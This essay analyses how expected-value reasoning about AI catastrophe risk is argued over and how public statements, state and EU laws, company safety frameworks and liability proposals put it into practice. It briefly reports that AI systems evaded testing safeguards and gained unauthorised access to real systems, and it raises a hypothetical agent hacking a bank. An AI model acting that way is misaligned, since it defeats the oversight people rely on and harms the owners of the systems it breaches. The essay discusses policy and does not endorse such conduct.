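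Another safeguard is to allow for moral uncertainty by giving weight to several moral theories instead of acting on one. A person who is 70% confident in utilitarianism might still refuse to lie because of the 30% they give to other theories. But theories that measure value differently are hard to compare. If we multiply our confidence in each theory by its stakes, a theory that counts 10^16 future lives can decide what we do even if we give it little credence. Karnofsky recommends "pluralism and moderation" but gives no formula. One reader replied that effective altruists already face strong pressure to be moderate, because they want to fit in and lead normal lives, and that more pressure could make them neglect important but unpopular causes.

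### Whether expected value is at fault

Ord thought that Karnofsky had treated two questions as one, whether to choose the option with the highest expected value and how to calculate expected value. On his view, a correct calculation would already account for unreliable estimates, other people who might act, and any harm to public trust, so most of the failures described here are mistakes in the calculation.

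A commenter who had supplied the mathematics for Karnofsky's post (presumably Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive) gave a different answer. He accepted maximising expected value as an abstract goal but thought explicit calculations usually mislead because they are too hard to do well. He compared them to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on Earth. This objection is serious even if Ord is right, because a method that works only when nothing important is missing is of little use to people who can't tell what they have missed. It applies to a company's expected-value case for joining the AI race as much as to a charity's estimates.

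The double-or-nothing bet is different because every outcome and probability is known. Anyone who would refuse to keep playing has to reject maximising expected value itself, for example by being averse to risk. Risk aversion strengthens the case for reducing AI risk, since it gives people more reason to prevent extinction. It also weakens a developer's case for accepting a 49% chance of killing everyone in exchange for a 51% chance of a future twice as good.

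## How laws, official reports and public statements use the reasoning

Politicians and company leaders have adopted parts of the argument for acting on AI risk, but they rarely give a probability. In most of their documents, they describe how bad the harm could be, compare AI with other dangers, or ask developers to show that their systems are safe. The drafters needed signatures or votes, so the wording is better evidence of what people could agree on than of how large the risk is.

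### Public statements

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Hinton and Bengio. The statement gives no probability and makes no proposal, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it, whether or not they wanted a pause in AI development.

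The October 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute goes much further. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely, and strong public support. The consensus condition is a very high standard of proof, since AI researchers' estimates of p(doom) would have to converge a great deal to meet it. The statement doesn't name anyone to judge whether the conditions have been met.

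In September 2026, 22 political leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. Their two main reasons for acting were that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and that leading scientists and executives were warning that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. The leaders asked for mandatory testing before release, and for governments to explore an international institution that could bring states together when AI passed certain capability levels.

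The Paris Call followed on November 9. Six countries and ten companies were the first to sign, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The version in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, lists nine countries and adds "verification" to the areas that need urgent results. That version names loss of control as a risk but doesn't estimate its likelihood.

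Both governments and companies signed the Paris Call, and its wording on testing is softer than September's. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Their firmest commitment is to build mechanisms for shutting down models, including during training and internal use. But it applies only to operations "within their control", which excludes copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak.

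Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave governments a year to develop a framework for managing AI risk with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also said that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety", as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports. Taken strictly, that would stop frontier development until safety research caught up. The framework he described is much milder, with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency and independent evaluation.

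The next day Guterres told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the companies behind them to account, and that AI needs the same standard (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). The comparison supports more than he asked for, because companies in all three industries need a regulator's approval before they can sell a new drug or airliner or start up a reactor.

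Both Guterres and the September signatories relied partly on warnings from company executives, some of whom had also signed the 2023 statement. Treating these documents as separate evidence of danger therefore counts some opinions several times. The incidents are better evidence because they show that safeguards have failed in practice, though on a scale far below a catastrophe.

### What company leaders ask for

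On November 30, 2026, the leaders of several AI companies asked for limits within hours of each other. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk from AI depends on how developers build it and how societies govern it, and that the right choices can make the risk very small. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. In the basic argument's terms, this is a claim about the risk reduction *d*, not the baseline *p*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimistic view instead of arguing for it.

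Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants to slow it down. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, his proposals include risk assessments, independent audits and a delay of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Under his proposals, the government could also block training or releases. The delay resembles the late pause Bostrom favours, because researchers would have the finished system to study.

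OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold, which puts the burden of proof on them. But the limits would be "evolving", which the education writer Stephen Downes thinks amounts to having none (Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*).

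David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and their smaller rivals can't. A $5 million audit would take 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, but half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei first called for a slowdown. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to let someone else write the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules would be bad.

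So far the American federal government has left AI risk largely to the companies. In September, six of them signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). VandeHei and Allen found no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

### Public opinion

Polls suggest that most Americans would accept slower progress in exchange for safety. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute released with its 2025 statement, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proved safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for restrictions, and "until proved safe" is easy to agree with when the question doesn't mention any downside.

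A 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, found that 80% of respondents wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. But respondents could have been thinking about privacy or fraud as much as extinction, and the pollsters didn't tell them how much slower development would be. To measure what people would give up to reduce the risk of extinction, a pollster would have to specify both the loss and the size of the reduction, as economists do when they estimate the value of a statistical life.

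The polls are more directly relevant to Häggström's demand for consent. They are some evidence that a majority of Americans would refuse permission to build superintelligence now, but they aren't evidence of what the other 96% of the world's population would decide.

### Official reports

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which more than 30 countries and international organisations support. The report calls the difficulty of acting on incomplete evidence an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may happen first. The 2026 edition describes both mistakes and leaves governments to decide which is worse. The more than 100 experts who wrote it disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI, so they were unlikely to agree on a probability.

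California's expert report of June 2025, which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing an AI safety bill, comes closer to an expected-value argument. It says that inaction would be extremely harmful if the people who expect the most extreme risks are right, but that it is uncertain whether they are. It also argues that governments can act on well-founded predictions without waiting for a disaster, since nobody needed to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm. That example makes the pessimists' case look stronger than it is, because physicists had a theory of nuclear explosions and nobody has a comparable theory of superintelligence.

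The report's history of tobacco regulation supports its recommendations better. Tobacco companies knew for decades that smoking was dangerous and hid the evidence, so the public and lawmakers made decisions without it. The report recommends transparency, outside assessment, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which would all reveal what AI developers know. These measures are partly meant to help find out how likely a catastrophe is.

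### What the laws require

SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", be able to shut a model down completely, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

Newsom agreed that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and applied strict standards to basic uses as well as risky ones. His stated objections were therefore to premises 3 and 4 of the basic argument, not to the claim that AI might cause a catastrophe.

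A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and must report serious incidents. They don't need state approval for the framework or the model.

| Law | Harm covered | Main duty | Must developers prove safety? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | Take reasonable care and withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk | Not to a regulator, but they could not release an unreasonably risky model | Vetoed |
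| California SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report incidents within 15 days | No | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Close to California's | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | No | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act (most capable general models) | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society, with no set number | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks and report incidents | No, but they must assess and reduce the risks | In force |

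New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028.

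California's law sets a far lower threshold for a "catastrophic" risk than the forecasts do. A catastrophe in the forecasts kills a tenth of the world's population, or 800 million people, which is 16 million times the state's threshold of 50. A legislator can therefore support the law without holding any view on extinction. The law's alternative threshold of $1 billion in damage is also roughly consistent with the threshold of 50 people under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, since 50 deaths at $14.2 million each come to $710 million.

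A small reduction in risk can justify a light legal duty. Suppose a disclosure law cost developers $100 million in total. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, it would break even if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 6.5 million. It is less clear whether publishing a document lowers that risk at all. It could if researchers or customers found a weakness in a framework and the company fixed it, but none of the three state laws lets an official stop a release because the framework is poor.

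The penalties are small too. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The companies it treats as large earn more than $500 million a year, so each fine is at most 0.2% of their annual revenue. In Europe the maximum is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion.

The EU law also comes closest to the language of expected value, because it defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of a harm. It doesn't require developers to multiply the two, and it sets no limit on the result. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such risk. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

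A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply with the EU's rules. It endorses the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess, and lists loss of control among the risks that developers must consider. Companies that sign promise not to go ahead with a model if they judge its systemic risks unacceptable. This promise is stricter than anything in the three state laws, but each company defines "acceptable" for itself.

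The state laws' main duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in revenue. Exempting smaller companies addresses Sacks's complaint about the cost of regulation, but it makes the laws more vulnerable to Newsom's complaint, because a smaller company could still release a dangerous open-weight model. A threshold based on what a model can do would avoid this problem, but someone would have to test small models to find out which ones exceeded it.

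*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, takes this approach. It would sort AI systems into hazard levels, as the government already does for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and require stronger safeguards for more dangerous systems. It would also place independent examiners inside AI companies. The proposal argues that the country can't wait to act until Americans are harmed, but like the other documents, it gives no probability of such harm.

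### Company safety frameworks

The frameworks that California requires grew out of policies that companies had already written. Most of these policies rely on capability thresholds. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, for example, a model reaches the "high" level in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI must then put certain safeguards in place before releasing the model.

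A capability threshold is easier to test than a probability of catastrophe, but it leaves out much of what determines that probability. Suppose a model would give each malicious user a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is about 1 in 10,000 if ten such people get access and about 1% if 1,000 do, even though the model's capability is the same.

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a compromise in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). Companies would first decide how much risk is acceptable and use that figure to set their capability thresholds. They would then make everyday decisions by testing capabilities, because risk estimates are still too unreliable. Outsiders would at least know how much risk a company was prepared to impose on them. Aviation regulators and dam engineers already publish such figures, but the leading AI companies mostly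 do not.

Some companies have weakened their promises to stop. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, and OpenAI's 2025 policy lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Both changes are defensible because one careful company can't remove a risk that its rivals create. But people most need such promises when competitors are reckless, so a promise that lapses then is less useful.

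California's SB 53 gives developers another incentive to promise less. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so a vague framework carries less legal risk than a strict one. Regulators could correct this by setting a minimum standard, which SB 53 lacks.

Companies sometimes slow down voluntarily. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic recently postponed releases and delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He doesn't say what evidence would lead it to that conclusion, so outsiders can't tell whether the company has kept its word.

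### Liability and the courts

Strict liability is another way to make developers take account of catastrophic risk. Under it, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. If a release has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 billion accident, the expected liability is $10 million, so the company has a reason to spend up to that much on preventing it. Nobody has to prove in advance that the system is safe or dangerous, and the company can use its own knowledge of the risk.

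The incentive from liability fails for the largest disasters. A company worth $50 billion can't pay for $1 trillion of damage, so it has reason to worry about only a twentieth of the loss. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages for the larger risk when a system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe.

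Suppose there are 100 such accidents for every catastrophe, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. Charging $100 billion for each accident would then cover the expected loss. This writes an expected-value calculation into law, with the usual weakness that a court would have to decide whether the ratio was 100 to 1 or a million to 1. The approach also works only if smaller accidents happen before a catastrophe does.

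Politicians have started to ask for some form of liability. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed at the November summit that an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in her country. The Paris Call recognises a need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, but it doesn't choose between strict liability and a rule that requires proof of carelessness.

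On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to halt the development and deployment of new models. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the nonprofits base their complaint on both the companies' own acknowledgements that AI might destroy humanity and the cyberattacks and other harm that AI systems have already caused. They argue that no other industry may treat the development of unsafe products as inevitable.

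The nonprofits' case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists practices that the complaint calls unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. By November 13, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had responded. Private plaintiffs under that law generally have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which is difficult when the worst harm hasn't happened.

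The executives' warnings are useful evidence that the companies knew about the danger, but they don't show how large it is. An executive may exaggerate the danger to attract investors or encourage rules that hurt smaller rivals, or play it down to keep selling. If courts punished companies for warning the public, executives would have a reason to stop, and governments would lose one of their few sources of information about systems that nobody outside the companies can examine.
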